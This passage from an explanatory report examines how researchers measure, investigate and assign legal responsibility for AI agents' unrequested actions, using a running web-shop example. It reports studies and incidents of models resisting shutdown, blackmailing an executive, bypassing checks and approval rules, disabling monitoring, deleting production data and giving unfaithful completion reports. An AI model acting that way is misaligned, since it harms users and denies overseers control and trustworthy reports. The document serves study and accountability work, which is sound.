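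The second score also depends on who decides what is acceptable and when, since approval after the fact is weak evidence. In a test, researchers can list the acceptable answers beforehand, as Peng did. They should allow a range where the user would. Otherwise, an agent that chose 10 minutes would lose points if the answer key listed only 15.

### Checking what the agent reports

Disclosure is the easiest of the three scores to automate for some kinds of element. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study that has no results yet, defines it for software libraries:

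coverage = libraries both used and named in the response / libraries used

A program can find the libraries by reading the code. To check actions, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares an agent's final message with its command log and counts runs in which the agent executed a destructive command without mentioning it. The same check would detect the deleted templates.

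*ForkSCOPE* (2026) mapped the decisions in 204 data analyses by AI and 19 by people. It found that about 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, which makes them harder to find.

A report can also mention the right thing but describe it wrongly. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in for the real client program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. An accurate report would have described the test and claimed nothing more.

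Wang and colleagues checked 61 final reports by coding agents against the agents' own records. Nine contained a claim that the records contradicted, and all nine described the work as complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure contained such a claim.

An agent could get a perfect disclosure score by listing every choice it made, down to the color of each button, but few users would read such a report. The evaluator could instead count only the choices a user would want to know about. If the token table and the tone don't qualify, the first agent disclosed 2 of 4. The score also doesn't measure whether the agent had permission to act, since reporting an unauthorized action doesn't make it authorized.

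## Finding the cause of unwanted behavior

The web shop's user has found out that the agent deleted the old mail templates without mentioning it, and wants to keep this from happening again. When somebody removed the former developer's note from the template folder and repeated the task, the agent left the templates alone. This suggests that the note prompted the deletion, but removing it may not solve the problem. The agent followed instructions from someone it wasn't working for, and it may well do so again if another folder contains an old note.

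The tempting conclusion relies on a common inference: if changing an instruction removes a behavior, the instruction caused the behavior and the model's own disposition did not. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain circumstances. The inference has four steps, and each can fail:

1. The behavior stopped. It may instead have taken a form that the researchers' measure misses.
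2. Only the instruction changed. The edit may also have had side effects, which a placebo edit can reveal.
3. The instruction therefore caused the behavior. The difference may be chance, or may come from the way researchers built the test.
4. The model's disposition therefore did not cause it. This doesn't follow even if the first three steps are sound.

An instruction and a model's disposition can both cause an unwanted behavior, so finding that one contributed doesn't rule out the other. When a dropped match sets dry grass on fire, the match and the dryness are both causes because the fire needed both. To learn about the disposition, an analyst has to keep the instruction and change the model, or look for a pattern of changes that only the disposition would explain.

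The kind of edit also affects what the analyst can learn. Deleting the developer's note removes something that encouraged the behavior. If the analyst instead adds "never delete files" and the agent stops, this shows that the agent obeys the rule but not why it deleted the files before. The best-known dispute about prompt edits is largely about an added prohibition of this kind.

### The shutdown dispute

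A 2026 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. A model had to solve math problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model managed to keep answering problems.

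The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarizes how the rates for three of the most capable models changed with the wording:

- With no instruction to allow shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.
- When the user prompt told them to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%.
- When the instruction added that they should comply even if it interfered with the current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67%.
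- When it said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4 resisted in 2%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment and concluded that unclear instructions explained the behavior better than a drive to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told in advance to allow shutdown, complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the rest, it repeatedly mentioned the unfinished math problems in its written reasoning. The team then told the model that shutdown took priority over everything else and that it should comply by requesting the next problem. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini did not resist in any of 500 runs. The result was the same when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced with a newer one.

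A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, supports the same conclusion. o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted when the wording was modeled on DeepMind's.

The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Most of the resistance that remained under Palisade's clearer instructions came from Grok 4, which the DeepMind team did not test. DeepMind also counted more strictly than Palisade, treating anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, so the difference in counting can't explain why DeepMind found less resistance.

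The wording might explain it. DeepMind's instruction clarified both what took priority and how to comply, so nobody can tell from these runs which addition mattered more. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's when the team tried them in DeepMind's environment.

Grok 4's 67% is hard to attribute to ambiguity, because the instruction already covered what to do if shutdown got in the way of the task. The claim that the wording was still unclear can't be tested if researchers judge clarity by whether the model complied. They could instead have people read each instruction before the experiment and say what it requires.

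### Whether an override shows that nothing was there

Critics of DeepMind's explanation reply that overriding a tendency with an instruction does not show that the tendency is absent. A "no smoking" sign may stop everyone in a room from smoking, but some may still want a cigarette. The DeepMind team partly agrees. It does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but argues that this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

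The team got a better answer from a control experiment that kept the original wording but moved the shutdown request to the end, after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini in all 500 of theirs. No instruction gave shutdown special priority here, so a strong general drive to survive should have appeared. The experiment can't rule out a weak drive that gives way to any plain request.

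Researchers also disagree about what would be reassuring. Many expect "instrumental convergence", meaning that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. On this view, a model that resists shutdown to finish some math problems is already worrying, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Others reply that a user who sets a goal in the prompt can also limit it there, while a goal that the model carried from one task to the next would be much harder to control.

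Both sides are partly right about the run. The user specified the goal of solving the problems, but no user asked the model to resist shutdown. The model filled that in as a means to the goal, so "the instruction caused it" is a poor description of the resistance, though a fair one of the goal.

Anthropic (2026) distinguishes harmful compliance, where a model follows a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where it acts on a motivation of its own. A model that resists shutdown to finish the user's math problems does not fit neatly into either category.

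Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from the study. It covered only one task, in which no model could do significant harm, and the resistance that survived clear instructions came largely from one of the 13 models. Thorstad also points out that the argument from instrumental convergence depends on an assumption about an agent's other goals, since an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to accept shutdown.

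Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about worrying behavior by the evidence they need:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Behavioral: the model does this at a certain rate | Measurements under stated conditions |
| Functional: the behavior has harmful effects | Consistent effects across realistic variations |
| Causal: this factor produces the behavior | Interventions, and tests of other explanations |

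By this standard, Palisade's study supports a behavioral claim, and Gupta and colleagues fault it for not testing simpler explanations than self-preservation. They accept a prompt, a scaffold, a training signal or something inside the model as the cause in a causal claim, so the DeepMind experiments give causal evidence about the prompt. Neither team identified a mechanism inside any model. All the models named here date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

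### Looking at what makes a behavior more or less common

A drive to survive and a habit of interfering with procedures would both make a model resist shutdown. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Propensity Inference* that researchers can separate these explanations by studying how the rate of a behavior changes, instead of the rate itself. A model that interferes to preserve itself should do so more when it is under threat and when interfering would work. Neither condition should matter much if the model interferes out of habit.

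The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as holding back a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 factors independently and at random, and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. Their statistical model is

odds of unsanctioned action = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + … + *c*₁₂)

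where *b* is a baseline for each model and scenario, and each *c* is the effect of one factor's current setting. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about five and the second by less than 1.2.

The four factors with the largest effects were giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. A threat to the model was not among them.

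Six of the 12 factors were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent calculating how to reach its goal. These explained the behavior about as well as the other six. This fits neither a model that only follows wording nor one that only pursues its interests, though Järviniemi and colleagues admit that they relied on judgment to sort the factors.

Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a problem in building such tests. Their first scenarios produced almost no misbehavior, so they adjusted them until some appeared. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and the misbehavior stops when they remove the threat. The threat may not have been special, because the researchers had tuned everything else to work with it, and almost any change might have stopped the misbehavior. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments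 on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models.

### Prism and the blackmail test

Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test puts a model in charge of email at a fictional company. The model reads that an executive will shut it down that afternoon and that the same executive is having an affair. The test measures how often the model blackmails the executive.

A 2026 investigation examined wording that the test normally leaves unchanged. It used Prism, a team of AI agents that edits a test, runs the versions and compares the results. The agent that reads the transcripts is not told which hypothesis is being tested or which version each transcript comes from, so its counts are less likely to be biased toward an expected result.

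One sentence in the system prompt encourages the model to use its full capacity and calls working independently from the user a strength. Prism ran GPT-4.1 with this sentence, without it, and with a placebo sentence about who maintains the workspace, 40 times each.

| Version | Used the secret as leverage | Openly threatened the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 85% | 30% |
| Sentence removed | 88% | 12% |
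| Placebo sentence | 90% | 10% |

The sentence made no detectable difference to whether GPT-4.1 used the affair. Open threats were less common in both versions without the sentence, as expected if its meaning matters. But each version had only 40 runs, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 12 comparisons.

In a later round, which gave a clearer result, Prism removed three cues at once: the same sentence, an instruction not to wait for confirmation, and an instruction to consider how the situation affected the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Each version ran 50 times.

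| Measure | Original | Three cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Used the secret as leverage in any way | 96% | 90% |
| Directed it at the executive | 74% | 26% |
| The test's own blackmail score | 78% | 26% |

GPT-4.1 mostly stopped threatening the executive and asked sympathetic colleagues to apply the pressure instead. This was almost entirely absent from the test's score, which counts only messages to the executive. Anyone relying on that score would have concluded that the three cues caused most of the blackmail, but the first step of that inference fails because the behavior had not stopped.

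The cause therefore depends on whether the question is about the model's plan or the means it used to carry it out. The cues strongly affected whom the model wrote to but had little effect on whether it used the secret to avoid shutdown. Wording that makes direct threats more likely can leave the overall use of the secret almost unchanged if the model was going to use it anyway.

This round had no placebo and can't show which of the three cues mattered. With 50 runs on each side, it could also have missed a real drop of 10 or 15 percentage points in the use of leverage.

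Telling the model that reviewers might read its private notes had a similar effect. In 80 runs per version, the share in which the model used the secret fell from 94% to 86%, which could be chance. The share in which it used the secret directly against the executive fell from 81% to 55%.

The model mattered far more than any of this wording. With the unedited prompt, GPT-4.1 used the secret in all 20 runs, while four Anthropic models never blackmailed anyone in 20 runs each. A cue's importance also varies by model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on investigating such incidents, cites an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which removing the cue about pursuing goals cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. When Prism removed the same cue alone, GPT-4.1's use of leverage barely changed (88% to 82%). The cue was a cause for Claude Opus 4.1 but, as far as 40 runs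 per version can show, not for GPT-4.1, so the wording alone cannot explain the behavior.

Prism's investigation also produced a false alarm. At first, removing that cue seemed to reduce how often Claude Opus 4.6 argued against its shutdown, from 88% of runs to 55%. With a more reliable way of classifying the messages and 60 runs per version, the rates were 78% with the cue and 75% without it.

### Model forensics

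Model forensics means investigating why a model took a worrying action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a bad action as misalignment if the model knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and as a mistake if the model caused harm without realizing it. A filter that blocks destructive commands until someone approves them may be enough for a confused agent, but an agent that means to do harm may look for a way around it.

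The article lists ten worrying cases for which investigators found benign explanations. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, appeared deceptive when it made up search results after receiving planted material that defamed Anthropic. The model had taken the material for a kind of attack it had learned in training to ignore.

Some of the ten explanations depend on inferring causes from edits, and not all are equally convincing. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would improve another model's general math skills, and it often copied the answers to the sample problems into the prompt. It stopped when the scaffold made it state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The article attributes the copying to poor judgment. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop once it had to report on its behavior, so the edit doesn't show which explanation is right.

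*Model Incrimination* (ICML 2026) describes a two-step protocol and tests it in six environments where models do worrying things. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to collect possible explanations. This reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the model, so they then edit the environment to test each explanation. Since nobody knows the true cause, they look for agreement between independent experiments.

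One of the cases began when Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for a certain type of error to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many such errors, which blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing them. Its reasoning included remarks about how much work the fixes would be. The investigators tested what different explanations predicted:

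| If this were true | Then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | Fewer errors to fix should mean fewer workarounds | They did |
| It believes it shouldn't fix the errors | Asked about the same situation in the third person, it should sometimes advise leaving them | It never did |
| It knows the developer would disapprove | After a workaround, it should more often choose a narrow review that would miss it | It never did |

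These edits point toward a disposition, because the workaround rate varied with the amount of work, which is hard to explain by the wording of the instruction. The evidence on whether the model knew it was doing wrong is weaker. It may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of reviews, or known and been unwilling to hide what it did. *Model Incrimination* reports limited confidence on this point.

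Aditya and Gerson used similar methods to study an action that some people would welcome. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added warnings for the investors.

| Version | Runs with warnings |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
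| Surveillance replaced with routine content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several possible motives removed together | About 3% |

The surveillance content was necessary for the warnings, but no single motive accounts for all of them. Some causes also masked others. For example, changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the warning rate after the researchers had removed several stronger motives.

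When the recipient was changed, the model gave warnings in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model motivated only by ethics would presumably have told the regulator more often, so the rates fit better with concern for people who had money at stake. The model's own explanations had not revealed this. They named many motives at once, and the motive cited most often was not the one whose removal had the largest effect. Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, never gave warnings in the same environment.

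For the web shop, an investigator could start with the agent's reasoning just before it deleted the templates. If the reasoning mentions the note, they could change the note's date or author, or rephrase it as a question, and rerun the task. If the agent deletes the files no matter who signed the note, the problem is that it doesn't check who is giving the order. If it obeys only notes that seem to come from the shop's owner, it may have made an understandable mistake about who its principal was.

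### CHIVE and explanations at scale

Investigations like these take people a lot of time. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated much of the work with a system called CHIVE, developed through Anthropic's fellowship program. It has four stages:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, 30 times each.
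2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behavior.
3. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior, editing the prompt and measuring how the rate changes.
4. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. Of the code's two inputs, "min" set the minimum, but "max" did not set the maximum. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 answers, and in 1 of 30 when the inputs were renamed "a" and "b".

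Other cases show why an investigator should test more than one kind of edit. A model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It also did this with other MATLAB prompts but never with two other programming languages, so the cause was a default for MATLAB rather than anything this user had written. Another model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and CHIVE traced this to a line in the system prompt telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". The line contributed to the behavior, but most people would not read it as permission to evade a review. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported cases in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission.

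Karvonen and colleagues relied on the measured effects of the edits rather than on CHIVE's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They used these effects to test claims that a particular edit would change a behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the claims in between. This gap is sensible because, with 30 answers on each side of the comparison, chance can move a difference by as much as 25 points either way. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once.

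They used the claims to test three interpretability tools, which try to describe what a model represents internally. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a claim was true, with or without a tool's help. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with predictors from two other companies. The tools often described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever a causal link between them. One tool's descriptions included an explicit link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behavior.

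Anthropic uses tools like these in its safety reports. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence" for now.

Asking the model itself may not help much either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behavior. Both improved substantially, but only to about the level of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. In a further test with two small models, each was trained on data about the other and predicted the other's behavior as well as the other did, so there was no sign that either had special access to its own reasons. If the shop's agent explains why it deleted the templates, that explanation still needs to be tested.

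A CHIVE investigation costs about one or two dollars, so a company could afford to run thousands. The method works best on behavior with a simple cause that someone can edit cleanly, and most of the behavior it found was fairly simple. It identifies which features of a prompt affect a given model's behavior, but not what happens inside the model or which training data made it respond that way. For the note in the template folder, it could confirm that the note mattered and perhaps which words did, but not why the agent relies on notes.

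### Incidents that nobody can rerun

All these methods require running the task again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that companies must at least keep the full message history and a copy of the files as they were. If the agent used a live outside service, investigators may need another model to imitate its replies. Investigators also rely on readable reasoning for their first hypotheses about the cause, so they will need another source if future models reason in a form that people can't read.

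Even well-equipped investigators can struggle to find the cause of a real incident. Anthropic examined cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models and suspected that changes in training were responsible. Its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

The shop's case is much simpler but depends on the same records. If the user tidies the template folder before anyone copies it, the note will be lost and investigators won't know to test the note.

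## Authority and responsibility for what the agent added

Suppose investigators reach the template folder in time and confirm that the former developer's note prompted the deletion. The web shop's user then knows where the deletion came from, but not whether the agent was entitled to delete the templates or who should pay for rebuilding them. Three questions need separate answers:

- Did a principal specify the element?
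- Did the agent have authority to supply it?
- Who is responsible if it causes harm?

Nobody specified the separate token table, but anyone who asks for a password-reset page can expect the programmer to add something like it. Conversely, if a user specifies a page that shows visitors other customers' email addresses, the company that built the agent might still share responsibility for the result.

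### Express and implied authority

Agency law determines when one person may act for another, and courts have long used it to interpret short instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which two persons, a principal and an agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot agree to anything, so these rules apply to it only by analogy.

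A human agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants it done. The authority is express if the principal stated it and implied if not. Implied authority covers acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook, a site for law textbooks, gives the example of a customer who asks for a car's brakes to be repaired. The customer doesn't have to approve each turn of the wrench, but hasn't authorized a research laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering brake parts is an intermediate case, which the request presumably covers if the repair needs them.

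For actual authority, the agent's belief that it may act has to come from the principal. In another example from Open Casebook, an assistant reads a magazine article, buys the boss a $5 coffee and has the seller bill the boss. The assistant probably lacks actual authority because the idea came from the article.

California's Civil Code has similar rules. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2319* lets an agent do everything "necessary or proper and usual" for the purpose of the agency. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2322* does not let the agent define the scope of the agency, however broad the principal's general words are. A principal can also create authority through carelessness. In a dispute over collected debts, the Supreme Court of California quoted a section under which implied authority includes whatever authority a principal "by want of ordinary care" allows the agent to believe it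 has.

An act beyond the agent's authority generally does not bind the principal to an outsider. Trans-Lex's *agent acting without or outside his authority* notes an exception for apparent authority, which arises when the principal's conduct leads the outsider to believe the agent is authorized to act. A principal can also ratify an unauthorized act by approving it afterward.

Ratification normally requires the principal to know what the agent did, and accepting finished work is poor evidence that they knew. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. If the web shop's user accepts the password-reset page without noticing the empty template folder, the user has not meaningfully approved the deletion.

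### The library, the login page and the templates

Adding the new library (element 8) was probably within the agent's implied authority. The page could have worked without it, but programmers routinely use libraries, so adding one is a usual way to do the job. That would change if the shop's guidelines banned new libraries or if this one required a paid license.

The login page (element 9) needs a more specific description than "updating the login page," which covers both adding a "forgot your password?" link and changing the colors and layout. The link is incidental to the request because customers have to find the password-reset page. The redesign is not incidental, but the broad description could make it seem authorized.

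The agent does not gain authority to make these choices by making them often. If it redesigned the login page every time, the redesign would become a default but would still be unauthorized.

The deleted templates (element 10) resemble the coffee. The agent probably had no authority to delete them. It acted on a note by a former developer, who was not one of its principals. The user's carelessness in leaving an old instruction in a folder the agent would read is an argument for authority. But the agent's belief that it had authority must also be reasonable, and a careful programmer would have checked whether the shop still used the templates before deleting what might be the only copy.

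What the shop owes its customers is a separate question. Suppose order confirmations stop and some customers, thinking their orders failed, buy the same thing twice. Employers can be liable for harm their employees cause in the course of their work, even through acts the employer never authorized. The doctrine of "frolic and detour" limits that liability. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong quotes the English judge Baron Parke, who held that a master remains responsible when a servant on the master's business detours to visit a friend, but not when the servant is on "a frolic of his own".

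The difference is one of degree. For a time, courts relied on whether the employee meant to serve their own purposes or the employer's. That test is hard to apply to an AI agent, which has no personal life. Tests of a model's disposition may show what makes an action more likely, but not that the model had purposes of its own. The agent redesigned the login page and deleted the templates while working on the shop, apparently for no purpose unrelated to the shop. Both acts look like detours, so by analogy with employment, the shop would be responsible to its customers for the deletion even though it never authorized it.

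### How often agents go beyond a request

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often coding agents exceed the authority that a harmless request gives them. Their benchmark, OverEager-Gen, counts an action as out of scope if it meets two conditions:

1. The prompt authorizes it neither explicitly nor implicitly.
2. It changes something in the agent's environment, or reads from a place the researchers have marked as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys.

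The benchmark has 500 scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to make a failing test pass. The test fails because a security check rejects it, and the agent replaces the check with code that lets everyone through. In another, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and the agent deletes a backup file containing the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials with four scaffolds and six models, using fixed rules to judge whether the agent had overstepped. Two people reviewed 50 runs. They upheld 19 of the 25 violations the rules had flagged and found none that the rules had missed.

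The researchers also tested what happens when the prompt states the scope explicitly. They used 76 hand-picked pairs of prompts that were identical except for a statement of what the user had consented to. All these runs used Claude Code as the scaffold:

| Model | Out-of-scope rate with the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

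When the prompt states the limit explicitly, the test shows whether the agent obeys a limit the principal specified. Without that statement, the agent must infer the limit from the request and the circumstances, as a human agent with implied authority does. A developer who tested only prompts that state the limit could conclude that GLM-4.6 never oversteps in Claude Code, although few real users write such statements.

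The size of the effect is uncertain. In the full set of 500 scenarios, where the wording, the files and other features also varied, stating the scope lowered the rate by only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 for MiniMax-M2.7, and both differences could be due to chance. Results on the hand-picked set were also unstable, with MiniMax's rate without the statement falling from 21.1% to 6.6% when the runs were repeated.

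The scaffold made a larger difference. Overstepping rates ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% in three permissive scaffolds and from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands. What an agent adds therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the instruction and the model. It is less clear that asking explains OpenHands' low rates, because the researchers had switched off confirmation prompts there too.

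A follow-up study casts more doubt on that explanation. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, ran 10,000 trials with the same four scaffolds and five models, and 19.51% counted as overstepping. The scaffold accounted for 56.1% of the variation between pairings and the model for 20.8%. The rest came from particular combinations of the two. But OpenHands, the most restrained scaffold in the earlier study, was now the worst:

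| Scaffold | OverEager-Gen, range over three models | SNARE, average over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–13.1% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 36.2% |

Much of the reversal probably comes from SNARE's broader definition of a violation. It also counts a run as a violation if the run ends with any file added or deleted that the scenario did not call for, even if the user would have accepted the change. In six of the 26 scenarios that most consistently triggered violations, the user explicitly allows the action. Some of the 19.51% may therefore be authorized work.

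SNARE's figure also does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the system looks for scenarios that cause trouble and runs more of them. It also adds pressure to the prompts, such as a claim that a demonstration starts in five minutes. One added phrase invites the agent to clean up anything else, which arguably widens the agent's authority. Both studies support the conclusion that the scaffold matters a great deal, but their results differ on which scaffold is safest because they define the limits of the agent's authority differently.

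### Incidents outside the laboratory

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can involve several. In 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, then discovered that it had bought a dozen for about $31. The counts cover only failures that became public, so they do not show how common each kind is.

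An explicit prohibition does not always stop an agent. In July 2025, a company founder was using Replit's coding agent under a freeze on all changes to code and all actions. The scaffold still gave the agent access to the company's production database, and the agent ran commands that deleted it. No theory of implied authority could cover the deletion, because the founder had expressly forbidden it.

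An agent can also have more access than authority without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues describe Kiro, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The permissions allowed Kiro to make the change, but the approval rule shows that they did not authorize it. Likewise, the web shop's agent could delete the template files because it had access to their folder, but access alone did not entitle it to delete them.

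Another incident resembles apparent authority. An AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor signed its replies "Sam" and told customers that a policy limiting them to one device had caused a login problem. No such policy existed, but customers reasonably took the answer as official because it came through Cursor's own support channel.

### The Davos sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a way to assign liability when an agent's own choices cause harm. One of its main cases, taken from a *New York Times* report, involves Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a sponsorship deal priced at 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him from the event.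 He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Yao recommends that courts examine the particular step that caused the harm and use the agent's log to answer four questions:

1. Did a human set an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally significant one, without confirmation?

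The sponsorship was connected to Heyneman's objective, since sponsors may get access to the event. Yao therefore treats it as an unauthorized means to an authorized end and compares the agent to an independent contractor. A person who orders a job is usually liable for the worker's wrongs only if they control how the job is done. Heyneman ordered a result, and the agent chose the contacts, the negotiating position and the terms. On Yao's account, the developer or the company that deployed the agent may be liable if it let the agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

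If no chain connects the harmful step to the user's objective, Yao treats it as a frolic. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective product, which means the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

Someone who hires a contractor can escape liability partly because the injured person can sue the contractor. The analogy fails here for an AI agent, which has no money and cannot be sued, so Yao assigns the contractor's share of liability to the company that equipped the agent. That may be good policy, but it does not follow from the ordinary rule. The Swiss businessman's case has the same problem. Under the California provisions in Justia's *Obligations Of Agents To Third Persons* (2007), a human who claims to act for someone else guarantees that they have the authority to do so, and the businessman could therefore have recovered the money from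 a human go-between who lacked authority.

Whether Heyneman owed the sponsorship money is a separate question of agency law. A request for a speaking slot hardly gives an agent actual authority to spend $31,000. The businessman would have to show apparent authority, which would depend on what Heyneman had done to make the agent appear authorized to act for him.

Yao's questions are harder to apply to the web shop because the category depends on how the objective is described. If the objective was to add a password-reset page, no chain connects it to deleting old templates, so the deletion is a frolic and the developer is liable. If the objective was to get password emails working properly through the existing mail service, deleting old templates could pass as a badly chosen means. Yao's version of a frolic is also considerably broader than the traditional doctrine's, under which the deletion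 looked like a detour, leaving the shop responsible to its customers.

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. Their agents should get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how reliable their information is, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Yao acknowledges that no one has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may start approving confirmation requests out of habit.

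### Terms of service and AB 316

Companies that sell coding tools have mostly assigned responsibility to their users. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 policy documents covering nine tools, as they stood in February 2026. Under these policies, the user typically owns the output and is responsible for it, however much the agent did independently. Treude observes that the terms treat delegating work to an agent as just another way of using a tool.

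The terms vary in how much risk they transfer:

- Cursor and Replit require users to cover certain losses the company suffers because of how they used the product.
- Anthropic's consumer terms put the use of "Actions", which include operating software, at the user's own risk. They limit the company's total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater.
- OpenAI protects business customers against some claims about output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

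Under terms like these, the origin of the deleted templates would matter little in deciding whether the user or the toolmaker is responsible, because the user accepted responsibility for the agent's work before it began. The shop's customers never accepted those terms, so the terms would not ordinarily prevent them from suing the toolmaker.

As Yao describes California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy as a standalone defense. If customers sued over the missing order confirmations, neither the shop nor the toolmaker could escape liability just by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. Either could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or that someone else was at fault. Unlike the terms of service, which move responsibility from one party to another, AB 316 bars this defense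 for all of them without setting how liability is divided.

### Whether the source should decide who pays

Sorting elements by source could help courts divide that cost, because the source often indicates who could have prevented the harm. The user can rewrite an unclear instruction, but only the developer can change a default that affects thousands of customers, most of whom will never see the pattern. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the model's provider, who shapes an agent through training, from the agent's owner, who shapes it through instruction files, tool permissions and deployment settings. Some rules for incomplete contracts put the cost of a gap on the party who had the missing information, for the same reason.

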